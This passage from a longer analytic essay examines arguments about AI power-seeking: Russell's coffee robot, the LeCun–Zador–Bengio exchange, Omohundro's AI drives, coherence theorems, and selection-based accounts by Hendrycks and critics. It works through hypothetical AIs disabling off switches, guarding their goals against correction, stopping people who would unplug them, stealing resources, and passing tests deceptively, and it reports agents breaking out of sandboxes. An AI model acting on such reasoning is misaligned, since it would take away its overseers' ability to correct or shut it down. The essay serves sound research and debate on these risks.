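But the right size for the penalty depends on the situation. If the chance that the owner intervenes rises from 5% to 20%, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.80 and disabling it is worth 0.89 after the penalty of 0.1, so the robot disables it. In the standing-order case, the penalty would have to exceed 83 cups. If designers know the most the robot could ever gain from its task, they could avoid this problem by making the penalty larger than that.

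A penalty also covers only what its designers thought of. Suppose the robot could lock the kitchen door behind it, which would take one step and keep the owner from stopping it just as well. If the penalty covers only the switch, locking the door is worth the full 0.99. Richard Mallah, another participant, made the general objection that there are "too many caveats" to add each one to an objective. A broader penalty on anything that makes the robot harder to stop would close the gap, but it would also penalize fitting a spare battery, which the owner wants the robot to do. The designers have to write a term that penalizes locking the door but not fitting the battery.

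LeCun's third reply is meant for such oversights, since people could add the missing term when they noticed the problem. But under the robot's current objective, an owner who might rewrite that objective is another obstacle to fetching the coffee. If there is a 5% chance that the new objective would stop the robot from fetching it, the original calculation still applies. This is why Bostrom's list includes keeping one's final goals unchanged. The safeguard therefore has to protect the update mechanism as well as the switch, and it has to be there from the start.

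### Would attacking people pay?

LeCun's last two replies concern whether a hostile machine would win. Zador used a similar thought to question whether it would attack at all, and whether switching off the human is the optimal solution. He argued that if the robot is not omnipotent, killing people is risky because they will retaliate and might build protector robots at least as well armed. If it is omnipotent, it has endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around the off switch. He guessed that the scenarios in which killing all humans is optimal are "close to a set of measure 0", meaning a set that a random choice has zero probability of landing in.

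To add retaliation to the model, let r be the chance that attacking the owner's control leads other people to stop the robot. Attacking is then worth 0.99 × (1 − r), which is more than the 0.95 from leaving the switch alone only if r is below about 4%. With a 5% chance of retaliation, attacking is worth 0.94. Zador has therefore found a real gap in the claim that the robot will *necessarily* press the button. Russell had left retaliation out of his model, and he replied that pressing the button is optimal in the process as he defined it. He compared Zador's objection to denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3.

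Zador may also be right that killing everyone is rarely the best plan, because a gentler one will usually do. But the force field is a gentler plan, and Russell pointed out that he is also trying to prevent robots that nobody can ever switch off. "Measure 0" is wrong for this wider class of actions, because resisting shutdown is the better choice for the robot over a range of values of γ, p and r. The values that favour it most are those of a very capable machine, which could keep r close to zero.

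In this exchange, rivalry discourages power-seeking, because other agents who can retaliate give the robot a reason to hold off. A battery can't retaliate, so Zador's objection doesn't apply in the empty building, and the robot protects itself there. Zador thought his opponents had overlooked the risk of retaliation because of their own evolutionary history. He wrote that humans focus on killing because it is one of the main solutions "we humans default to". But Russell's robot chooses its plan by comparing 0.99 with 0.95, and a designer with no violent instincts would get the same answer.

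LeCun again appealed to evolution, arguing that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do, since otherwise orangutans would seek to dominate. This would be a good objection if orangutans could work out that dominating others would serve their ends and still didn't seek to do it. But by LeCun's own account, dominating others wouldn't serve their ends, so the comparison can't show how strongly a subgoal would drive a planner that did have a use for it.

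### Who would build such a machine

After this the participants argued less about the robot and more about its designers. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher, agreed that it would be easy to build a coffee machine with no regard for human values, but asked why anyone would. Russell answered that people do it all the time, because the standard approach in AI is to fix an objective and optimise it, as when social media companies select content to maximise clicks. Mallah added that there is strong economic pressure to sell AI before it is safe enough.

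Bengio then summed up the debate. LeCun and Zador say people would be stupid to build in an instinct for dominance, and Russell replies that dangerous behaviour can come from subgoals without one. They also say people would be stupid to leave out laws protecting humans. Russell replies that nobody yet knows how to write such laws without gaps, which a powerful AI could exploit much as powerful corporations use loopholes to act legally but immorally. Bengio thought the disagreement depended on whether people can solve this problem. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell, given the stakes, was not. He also worried that a single person might release a dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed for power.

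This summary is fair, and it shows how far the discussion had moved from the article's claim that AI would lack a motive. By the end of the thread, LeCun's case rested on the competence of the people who write AI's objectives.

LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He took this to show that people correct bad objectives when side effects appear. Russell took the same facts as proof of his own point. He said the platform was not very smart but was very powerful because it reached billions of people, "and yet they put the wrong objective function into it". He added that it still ran inside a corporation designed to maximise profit, so nobody could switch it off.

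Each of them is partly right. Intelligent people did give a powerful system a bare objective, which LeCun had said only the unbelievably stupid would do, but they also changed it. That change is weak evidence about the coffee robot, because the software that ranked Facebook posts could not plan to stop its engineers. LeCun made the same point about the AI of 2019, which developers trained in advance and which then did its task "with no regards to the objective". In this part of the debate, competition comes up only as a reason for companies to choose crude objectives and sell too early.

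LeCun suggested to Perrigo that the market would also help, since an AI with a built-in drive to dominate would be useless and "nobody would buy it anyway". He is probably right about a machine with such a drive. Buyers would find it harder to reject the coffee robot, because it fetches coffee reliably and causes trouble only when someone tries to stop it.

### After 2019

Bengio became more worried about the behaviour the thread had discussed. Goldman (2026) writes that he had been one of the industry's most alarmed voices for several years, particularly about AI systems' potential for self-preservation and deception. In January 2026 he said his new research had made him more optimistic, but by November he was warning in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that society isn't ready.

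LeCun has not changed his mind. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he says that even if AI systems become better than people at scientific research, "we will still be their boss", because people will tell them what to work on. But the coffee robot's owner also tells it what to work on, so giving orders is not enough to keep control.

By 2026, AI systems were acting on their own far more than in 2019. That July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing them to. LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents, and said that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

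If LeCun is right, no instinct was involved, which fits his view that machines don't inherit our drives. It fits Russell's view just as well, because the coffee robot also does exactly what its objective specifies. But LeCun's account undermines his main reply in 2019, that a badly designed objective was dangerous only in "a fantasy world" where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines but foolish enough to leave out the safeguards. He now says that leading laboratories have built powerful agents with horribly designed safeguards.

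On 12 October 2026 Yann LeCun told a meeting in Seoul that an AI takeover is science fiction. According to the Korean report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he argued that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, that progress will be gradual, and that with proper standards developing AI is safer than building jets. These claims about capability and engineering support his confidence better than the example of orangutans does. Russell's coffee robot shows that a machine can have reason to resist its owner without any inherited urge to dominate, and even without a rival, but it doesn't show that real systems will have objectives as simple as "fetch the coffee". Russell chose that objective to make the calculation easy, and adding one term of the right size and scope would have changed the result.

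## The view that having a goal is enough: Omohundro's economics of choice

Russell gave his robot a goal and a chance of being switched off, then worked out its best plan. Eleven years earlier, Stephen Omohundro had argued more generally that almost any sufficiently powerful AI, whatever its design or goal, would become the kind of agent such calculations apply to, and would then protect itself and gather resources. He made the argument in a ten-minute conference talk in Memphis in March 2008 and later published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009).

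This version of the argument borrows from economics more openly than any other, so it is the first place to check whether the case for power-seeking relies on a hidden assumption about markets. In the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), the paper behind the talk, Omohundro writes that self-improving systems will represent their goals as "economic utility functions" and try to approximate "rational economic behavior".

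### From chess to spaceships

Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He counts a system as intelligent if it tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to succeed, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system.

Once the robot can change its own software, a better learning algorithm would improve its play for as long as it runs, but a change that subtly altered its goals would do equally lasting harm, judged by the goals it has now. It therefore has reason to study itself before it changes anything, and to start by stating its goals clearly enough that later versions will keep to them. This reasoning doesn't depend on a rival or on anyone objecting to the changes, though Omohundro does imagine engineers who try to prevent self-modification. He expects the robot to find a way round them, perhaps by building a second machine to run the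 new code.

In the next step of Omohundro's argument, the robot becomes an expected-utility maximiser. He relies on the expected utility theorem, which von Neumann and Morgenstern proved and later economists extended. In his summary, an agent either acts as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function or is open to exploitation. He defines exploitation as losing resources "with no compensating benefit, according to its own values", so an agent can be exploited even if no rival, or anyone else, receives what it loses.

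The robot then protects its goals and itself. If it came to care about something other than chess, it would play less chess, so given its present goal, it should prevent the change. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books but ends up burning them because of a random mutation or a malicious arsonist's suggestion. The arsonist is a rival, but the risk of mutation alone would be reason enough for the agent to guard its goals. The robot should also protect itself, because it can't play chess once it stops running, whether its owner or a lightning strike stops it.

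Finally, the robot acquires resources. Omohundro lists space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). Any computation or construction uses them, so having more helps with almost any goal. In an earlier talk (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro 2007), he predicts that a chess machine with a long time horizon would want to build a spaceship, because most resources are in space. This stage depends on physics and the robot's goal, and it would apply equally to a robot alone in the universe.

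The same talk includes a piece of economics that involves no market. A designer dividing the space in a body between heart and lungs should adjust their sizes until a little more space would do equal good in either organ. Economists use this rule to divide a budget, and a self-improving AI could use it to divide its memory and processing power. The rule applies even to someone like Robinson Crusoe, who has scarce resources and nobody to trade with.

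Omohundro also compares his AIs to American corporations, which he describes as having a mandate to maximise profit, and mentions a documentary's conclusion that many companies behave like sociopaths. His reasons for expecting AIs to acquire resources come before this comparison and don't depend on it, though critics such as Chiang might see it as an open admission that he is projecting corporate behaviour onto AIs.

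### Three cities, with and without a trader

The expected-utility stage is the most likely to contain a hidden competitor, because its standard defense is a story about a trader. Omohundro imagines an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, so wherever it is, it would rather be somewhere else. Suppose it would pay up to $150 for each move it prefers and starts in Chicago with $3,000.

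In the version with a trader, the trader owns a flat in each city and charges $100 for a swap. The agent pays to exchange Chicago for New York, New York for Memphis, and Memphis for Chicago. It is then back in its old flat with $300 less. After ten rounds it has no money and the trader has $3,000. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. The trader is a rival in the strictest sense, since all the money the trader gains comes from the agent.

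In a version without a trader, the agent lives alone among three empty cities, with a car and $3,000 worth of fuel. Each drive burns $100 worth, so after the same ten rounds the agent is stranded in Chicago. It has lost just as much as before, though nobody is richer. Omohundro's 2007 talk has only this version, with an agent that drives in circles between Palo Alto, San Francisco and Berkeley, which he compares to a dog chasing its tail.

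So circular preferences can cost an agent money even without a rival, but the loss is less reliable than when a trader exploits them. If each drive burned $200 worth of fuel, the lone agent would stay at home and lose nothing, because no move is worth that much to it. A trader would never charge that much, and by charging $149 could take almost everything the agent was willing to pay.

A trader can also look for flaws and design trades to exploit them, whereas roads and weather expose flaws only by chance. Bales (2023) argues in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that outside events can lead an agent into a losing series of choices, but that this gives it reason to fix only the flaws likely to come up naturally. The agent would need to fix every flaw only if an adversary might target any of them. Rivals therefore affect how much consistency an agent needs more than whether inconsistency ever harms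 it.

### Self-inspection in place of a market

Omohundro agrees that competition is the usual source of rational behaviour. In a market, other traders look for a person's irrational habits and make money from them. In nature, competing species exploit one another's irrational behaviour, and natural selection tends to remove it. But he points out that both processes act only on flaws that competitors are already exploiting.

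His 2007 talk illustrates this with a bird that saw its reflection in a shiny car bumper and took it for a competitor. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. The bird's ancestors had not lived among bumpers, so selection had never removed the flaw. If shiny bumpers were everywhere, males that ignored them would soon have more offspring than males that attacked them.

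Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to consider "not just threats that currently exist but all possible vulnerabilities", and to remove flaws before anyone exploits them. The agent in the three cities could look at a map, see that a round trip would bring it back to Chicago with less fuel, and give up one of its three preferences. It would correct the flaw because it foresaw the loss, without first having to lose money to other people in a market.

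For that to happen, the AI has to represent its own preferences well enough to notice the circle, and be able to change them. It also has to care about the fuel. An agent that cared only about being in a better city than the last one would have no reason to think the trip was a waste. And the repair has to be worth the effort, as Omohundro allows when he says the AI will remove its flaws "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

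Self-inspection doesn't completely remove rivals from the argument, either. Some flaws would harm the AI only if a clever trader exploited them. An AI that fixed those flaws would be protecting itself against a trader it had only imagined, and an AI certain of always being alone would have no reason to fix them. Omohundro's "all possible vulnerabilities" makes most sense for an AI that expects to meet other agents.

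Bales doubts that advanced AI systems would necessarily modify themselves in this way, and describes a drawback of doing so. Suppose the agent in the three cities designs a successor that is consistent because it prefers Memphis to Chicago. The successor would pay to move from Chicago to Memphis. But the present agent prefers Chicago, so it would see the successor as paying to make things worse. An agent has to override one of its current preferences to become consistent, and Omohundro expects agents to resist changes to their goals. He could reply that an agent will protect its goals fully only once they are consistent, but he would still have to explain why the agent would make them consistent in the first place.

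### What the theorem leaves out

By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. The options in these conditions include gambles:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
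- Independence: its preference between two options stays the same if both are combined with an equal chance of some third outcome.
- Continuity: roughly, no outcome is so bad that it would refuse even the tiniest risk of it for the sake of something better.

The theorem is not about losing money or fuel. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that AI safety researchers have often cited it and similar theorems as proof that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will make choices that are worse by its own standards. Thornley traces this claim to a longer paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), in which Omohundro tries to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities. The derivation works only if breaking any of the four conditions exposes an agent to a loss, and Thornley finds that Omohundro overlooked two of them,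 completeness and continuity.

An agent could lack complete preferences. For example, someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album might prefer neither, and still prefer neither if a dollar were added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because someone indifferent between two piles of ten dollars would prefer whichever pile gained an extra dollar.

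A trader might try to exploit the gap. You own the egg and a dollar, and you swap them for the album, since you don't prefer what you have. Then you swap the album for the egg alone, for the same reason, and you have lost a dollar. But your preferences didn't require the second swap. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. Under this policy you keep the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar, which you turned down.

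If an agent knows which trades are coming and has no circular preferences, this policy protects it from every money pump of this kind and never requires it to act against a preference. A self-improving AI could therefore inspect itself, find a preferential gap and safely leave it alone. The agent in the three cities cannot protect itself this way, because wherever it stops, it would rather be in another city.

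Continuity is also hard to defend by arguing that violating it leads to losses. Bales imagines an AI that assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of that outcome, and the same to avoid a 1% or 0.01% chance. Paying may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, since each payment reduces the risk.

One reader answered Thornley by proving a small theorem about losses. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay for each possible move. If those prices don't add up to more than zero on any round trip, the agent's preferences don't go in circles. The agent in the three cities fails this test because the prices on its round trip add up to $450. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only circular preferences, which is much less than showing that an agent maximises expected utility.

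The reader also mentioned a possible objection to the theorem's assumption, that "there's no one to actually run the money pump on the agent". This is true of an agent without rivals, but the lone driver example shows that such an agent can sometimes run the pump on itself, though only if getting from place to place uses few enough resources.

### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Suppose the theorem did everything Omohundro wanted. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, showed that we would still know almost nothing about what the AI would do. Take any policy at all, and let h be everything that has happened so far and a be an action. Then define a utility function as follows:

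U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step by doing what it was going to do anyway, and any other behaviour would score less, so it perfectly maximises this function. This is true even of the agent that drives in circles until it runs out of fuel.

Bales gives a similar example, in which an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent may simply have wanted a banana, then a carrot, then an apple, even though it looks like the victim of a money pump.

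Such an agent may have no use for power. A creature that wanted only to twitch on the ground in a particular pattern could maximise its utility function without extra resources. An agent has reason to seek resources only if it cares about outcomes that they help bring about. John Wentworth and David Lorell include this condition in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, where the agent values only the final state, with no reward for earlier steps. They point out that if earlier steps could carry arbitrary rewards, every policy would be optimal for some set of values.

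Shah's argument shows decisively that we can't infer from an AI's consistency that it has dangerous goals. It is weaker against Omohundro's talk, where he assumes from the start that the system is trying to accomplish something. Shah leaves open the separate argument that people are likely to build AI systems with goals of this kind.

If an AI has such goals, it doesn't need to be an expected-utility maximiser to find resources useful. Suppose a robot plays chess and checkers and has a preferential gap between them, so that it would not trade games of one for games of the other at any fixed rate. By the theorem, it doesn't maximise expected utility. But it still prefers ten games of each to five, and if more electricity would let it play the extra games, it has a reason to get more electricity. Its preferences would fail to settle the choice only if getting the electricity meant playing less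 checkers in order to play more chess. Thornley's objection therefore removes most of the support for the expected-utility stage of Omohundro's argument but leaves much of his reason for expecting AI to acquire resources.

### How strong is the pressure?

A weaker form of the expected-utility stage might still be true if something tends to make capable AI systems more consistent, though not perfectly consistent. Bales argues that the benefits of complete consistency are smaller than they seem. To exploit an AI's circular preferences, someone has to know about them and own the relevant goods. Such a person could also exploit the AI in simpler ways, such as lying to it or threatening it, and consistent preferences wouldn't protect it from either.

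Consistency also takes effort. Calculating expected utility over a detailed description of the world requires more computation than any real system can do. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, likewise concludes that strictly applying expected utility theory confines AI to "small worlds", or narrow and simple applications. An AI that might lose money to better-informed investors would often do better to put its effort into learning about the stock market than into becoming more consistent.

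Bales supports this with the example of company boards. Companies face ruthless competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, like the agent in the three cities. Since such boards survive, either circular preferences do little harm or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

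This also complicates the charge that Omohundro took his agent from the market. Naudé quotes two computer scientists who say that AI researchers are trying to build "a synthetic homo economicus", the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. But that agent is an idealisation, and competition has not made real companies or people perfectly rational. Omohundro says that the theory will describe AIs much better than it describes humans, which may be wrong but is not a claim about how companies behave.

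Bales does accept that AI systems will probably come closer to maximising expected utility than they otherwise would, especially in situations they often face, and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk. Removing every rival would eliminate most of that risk, but a lone AI would still have reason to avoid wasting fuel on journeys it often makes.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that a similar pressure exists. Grace agrees that an observer can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function, but replies that the system's actual preferences matter instead. In one of Grace's examples, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, switches to a $7 version that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for something no better than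 the $5 membership. If the assistant prefers its user to have more money, it has a reason to change, even if an observer could say it wanted exactly that series of purchases.

Grace expects the changed assistant to resemble the old one but waste less. It is unlikely to start valuing dolphin rides, or one particular series of purchases, for their own sake. An agent that wastes less will usually pursue its goals more effectively. Consistency can therefore make harmless twitching less likely without ruling it out.

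Grace describes three ways this pressure could act: an agent might reform itself, its makers might reform it, or consistent agents might defeat inconsistent ones in competition. Only the third requires competing agents. The assistant's makers would want to stop it from wasting their customers' money even if no other company sold assistants. The gym gains from the assistant's mistake, but the makers would have the same reason to fix the assistant if it left the lights on.

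Grace acknowledges that it's unclear how strong the pressure is. Humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, but this doesn't prove that AI systems will stay inconsistent, because computers have learned some things much faster than humans did. Neither Grace nor Bales offers a measurement that would show how consistent AI systems will become.

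### An AI with a theorem to prove

One of the oldest examples of an AI that needs resources involves no market and no perfectly rational agent. Someone asks a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and the machine takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for the job. The example is usually credited to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, though *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, says only that the idea "possibly originates" with him. In the entry's larger version, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone in the process.

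Minsky's machine takes over the Earth because it prefers having a proof to not having one, and more computing power makes a proof at least slightly more likely. That preference can't be circular or incomplete, since it concerns only two outcomes. Unlike human mathematicians, who often race to be first with a proof, the machine isn't competing with anyone, and it has nothing to sell and no reason to care who gets the credit.

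The example depends on the machine having no other concerns. Otherwise, like Chiang's mathematician, it might settle for the computers it had. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the computer-checked proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude got ahead of him near the end. Such bounded work can't test what an AI would do if it alone decided how many resources to devote to the problem.

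### Where rivals come back

Other agents matter again when Omohundro describes how an AI would get resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) gives two reasons for an AI to acquire them quickly. It could use them for longer, and it would gain a "first mover advantage in preventing others from using them". Only the first applies to an AI that is alone. It should still hurry to collect sunlight, because any it misses is lost. But it could leave a distant asteroid until it needed the metal, whereas an AI with rivals might have to claim the asteroid now.

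If others already have the resources, Omohundro expects AI systems to get them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Each of these requires another agent, although in trade that agent is a willing partner rather than a victim. For example, the chess robot might rob a bank to pay for chess tutors. It is willing to steal because its utility function gives no weight to the bank's customers. Whether it can gain only at their expense depends on how scarce the resources are.

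The 2013 version also repeats the example of an owner who wants to unplug the robot. If the robot believes a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, much as Russell's coffee robot had a reason to disable its off switch.

Rivals can also make an AI less aggressive. In his 2007 talk, Omohundro suggests that a weak system could protect its energy by scrambling it with a key only it holds. If a stronger system attacked, the weak one would throw away the key and leave the attacker with nothing useful, so the stronger system would do better to trade.

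Competition can even give an AI reasons to change its goals. Omohundro credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the idea that an AI facing an enemy might gain by adding a desire for revenge to its own utility function and letting the enemy see it, since an enemy that expects revenge may not attack. Omohundro adds that a defeated AI might avoid destruction by accepting new goals that preserve some of its old ones, and that a very poor AI might let a marketer pay it to promote products. A chess robot without rivals would have none of these reasons to adopt any goal besides chess.

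## The view that competition is a real cause

Omohundro begins with one machine and its goal, and brings in rivals later. Other writers make competition an explicit premise. They expect AI systems to gain power at people's expense because companies and governments compete, and some think this could happen even if no AI ever tried to gain power.

### Lewontin's conditions

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, makes the case in evolutionary terms. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection:

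- Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
- Retention: later members tend to resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

These conditions don't mention genes, so they can apply to products as well as animals. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example. Microsoft required Internet Explorer for some websites and stopped users from removing it, but people left it for better browsers. Microsoft's current browser uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

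AI systems vary because several companies build them and customers then adapt them. Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI not to break the law and a less scrupulous one telling its AI not to get caught. But all copies of a model are identical until someone gives them different instructions or training, so there is less variation than one would expect from the number of running systems.

Retention is easy to show. Developers copy code from one version to the next. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse data, designs and training environments that worked before. They also imitate their competitors.

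AI systems differ in fitness because people buy and copy some and retire others. Hendrycks expects useful systems to spread, along with systems that gain influence, are hard to switch off or merely seem useful. Suppose a company runs two AIs and depends on one of them so heavily in its daily work that removing it would cause chaos. When the company cuts back, it will probably drop the other one, whether or not the first AI planned to become hard to remove.

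So AI development meets all three conditions, but this shows only that some traits will spread. In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a stricter version in which the trait has to be part of the reason some systems leave more copies. For power-seeking to spread by selection, it must make people more likely to keep or copy a system, or help the system copy itself.

### How a small advantage adds up

Hendrycks supports the conditions with the Price equation, which describes how a trait becomes more or less common. If copies are faithful, it says that

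change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / average of w,

where z measures the trait and w is the number of copies a system leaves in the next round. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more copies.

Suppose half of all AI agents ask before spending their owner's money (z = 0) and the other half, the bold ones, don't (z = 1). Owners find that bold agents work faster, so each bold agent leaves 1.2 copies on average and each cautious one leaves 1. The covariance between z and the number of copies is 0.05, and the average number of copies is 1.1, so the bold share rises by 0.05/1.1, or about 4.5 percentage points, from 50% to 54.5%. If the advantage lasts, the bold share reaches 86% after ten rounds and 97% after twenty. This can happen even if no agent changes its behaviour and no owner wants most agents to be bold.

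The extra 0.2 copies come from owners who would fall behind if they used the slower kind. Now suppose a single developer with no competitors supplies everyone. If it dislikes bold agents, it can stop copying them, and none will be left after one round. Hendrycks describes a similar case in which a fictional company, OpenMind, discovers how to build human-level AI and dominates the market, so its trustworthy researchers decide what nearly all such systems are like. He considers this highly improbable, but the story shows he knows that his argument depends on competition. He also says that "unprecedented global and economic coordination" could thwart natural selection.

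### What selection would favour

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. He uses the word as biologists do, for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. By this definition, an AI that takes over someone's job can be selfish even if it has no concept of humans. Selfishness is therefore much easier to establish than power-seeking, which requires a system to choose actions because of their consequences, or at least to choose them reliably. An AI could end up running half an economy without seeking power, because managers kept handing it work.

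Hendrycks gets from selfishness to power-seeking by arguing that an agent with more influence and resources "will be better at accomplishing its creator's goals", so its creator will keep using it. This is the usefulness claim again, which holds even without rivals, as in the example of the rover on an empty planet. Selection adds a reason to expect agents to pursue power. Thorstad pointed out that an agent may leave useful power alone. If Hendrycks is right, such agents can exist, but customers will tend to replace them with agents that take it.

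Selection also works against some kinds of power-seeking. Hendrycks thinks a paperclip maximiser would do badly among AIs without such "senseless obsessions", and that an agent that hoards power may do worse than one that shares it with similar agents. He therefore replaces instrumental convergence with "fitness convergence" and expects many moderately power-seeking systems instead of one fanatical one, so refuting the story of the lone maximiser does not refute his argument.

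### Losing influence without a scheming machine

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their future even "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI.

The argument starts with the reasons economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer these institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but the institutions also depend on people to do the work. Wages have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. A café chain caters to people's tastes because they have money, and most have money because somebody needs their labour.

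If AI does the work better for less, that link breaks. Companies that insist on close human oversight work more slowly than their competitors and lose business to them. Investors put money into firms that can expand by copying software. Young people have less reason to spend years learning work that a machine may soon do, so employers come to depend on machines even more. Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist such pressures "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

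In the milder outcome, people stay rich, perhaps from shares or a basic income, but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Each AI might do exactly what its owner asks, so making individual systems obedient would not prevent either outcome.

Without competing companies, most of the pressure to automate disappears. A monopolist could keep its human managers without fear of losing customers to a faster firm. But it would still save money by replacing them, so the motive to automate doesn't depend entirely on rivals.

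Another step in the argument may not depend on competition. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits needs its citizens' labour less and so has less reason to give them a say in government. That would be true even if it were the only government in the world. Rivalry between governments could help citizens for a while if their rulers still needed them as soldiers.

### Breeding instead of blind selection

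In *The Selfish Machine?*, a long reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more offspring than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from reproducing.

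They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses a broad meaning, which includes breeding, to argue that selection will act on AI, but then predicts selfishness from what happens in the wild, where selection is blind. The Price equation illustrates the problem because it applies whether fitness (w) depends on predators or on a breeder.

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. They argue that AI systems are thoroughly domesticated because engineers decide which models to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild. Developers also combine ideas from many sources and redesign systems in large leaps, whereas evolution in nature mostly works through small inherited changes.

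This is a good objection to inferring selfishness directly from the three conditions. It doesn't show that the results of breeding will be safe, and Boudry and Friederich don't claim that it does. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be a grave danger if they "went feral", meaning that they escaped human control and copied themselves while competing for computing power.

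An AI might also fool its breeders by behaving well only during tests. Boudry and Friederich reply that only an already selfish AI would do this, so deception can't explain how selfishness arises. They add that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and responding. But variation could produce a little selfishness to begin with, and tests that detect it could still catch too few selfish AIs to stop it from spreading. In the example of the spending agents, developers would have to find and withdraw one bold agent in six each round to cancel the bold agents' advantage. If they caught only one in ten, bold agents would still make up 82% of the population after twenty rounds. Whether designers would tighten their tests in time depends on how much that would cost them.

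### Who controls the breeder

Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison with breeding. He answers that people who choose AI systems often have little choice, because a company that breeds a gentler but less effective AI loses business to one that doesn't. The company's decisions therefore follow the market, whatever its staff would prefer. Hendrycks sees little point in distinguishing breeding from natural selection if the breeder selects whatever wins.

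Boudry and Friederich respond that competition can select for safety if customers and regulators demand it. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to expensive settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, although some critics predicted that competition would erode its standards.

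The aircraft example applies only partly to AI, because airline passengers choose the product and also suffer if it fails. A company that buys an AI may want it to be obedient to the company and ruthless towards everyone else, much as the owner of a guard dog does. Market pressure would then favour systems that gain power for their owners, and other people's safety would depend on regulation and on the owners keeping control of those systems. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate than reactors, because it has so many uses and even its makers poorly understand how it works.

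War weakens the breeder's control further. Hendrycks imagines commanders who will certainly lose a war unless they give AI weapons more autonomy, which carries a 10% chance of losing control of them. Let losing the war be worth 0, winning it 1 and losing control −L, and suppose the commanders win if they grant autonomy and keep control. Granting autonomy then has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1L, which is better than losing the war if L is below 9. Without an enemy, they could keep control and lose nothing, so they would have no reason to take the 10% risk.

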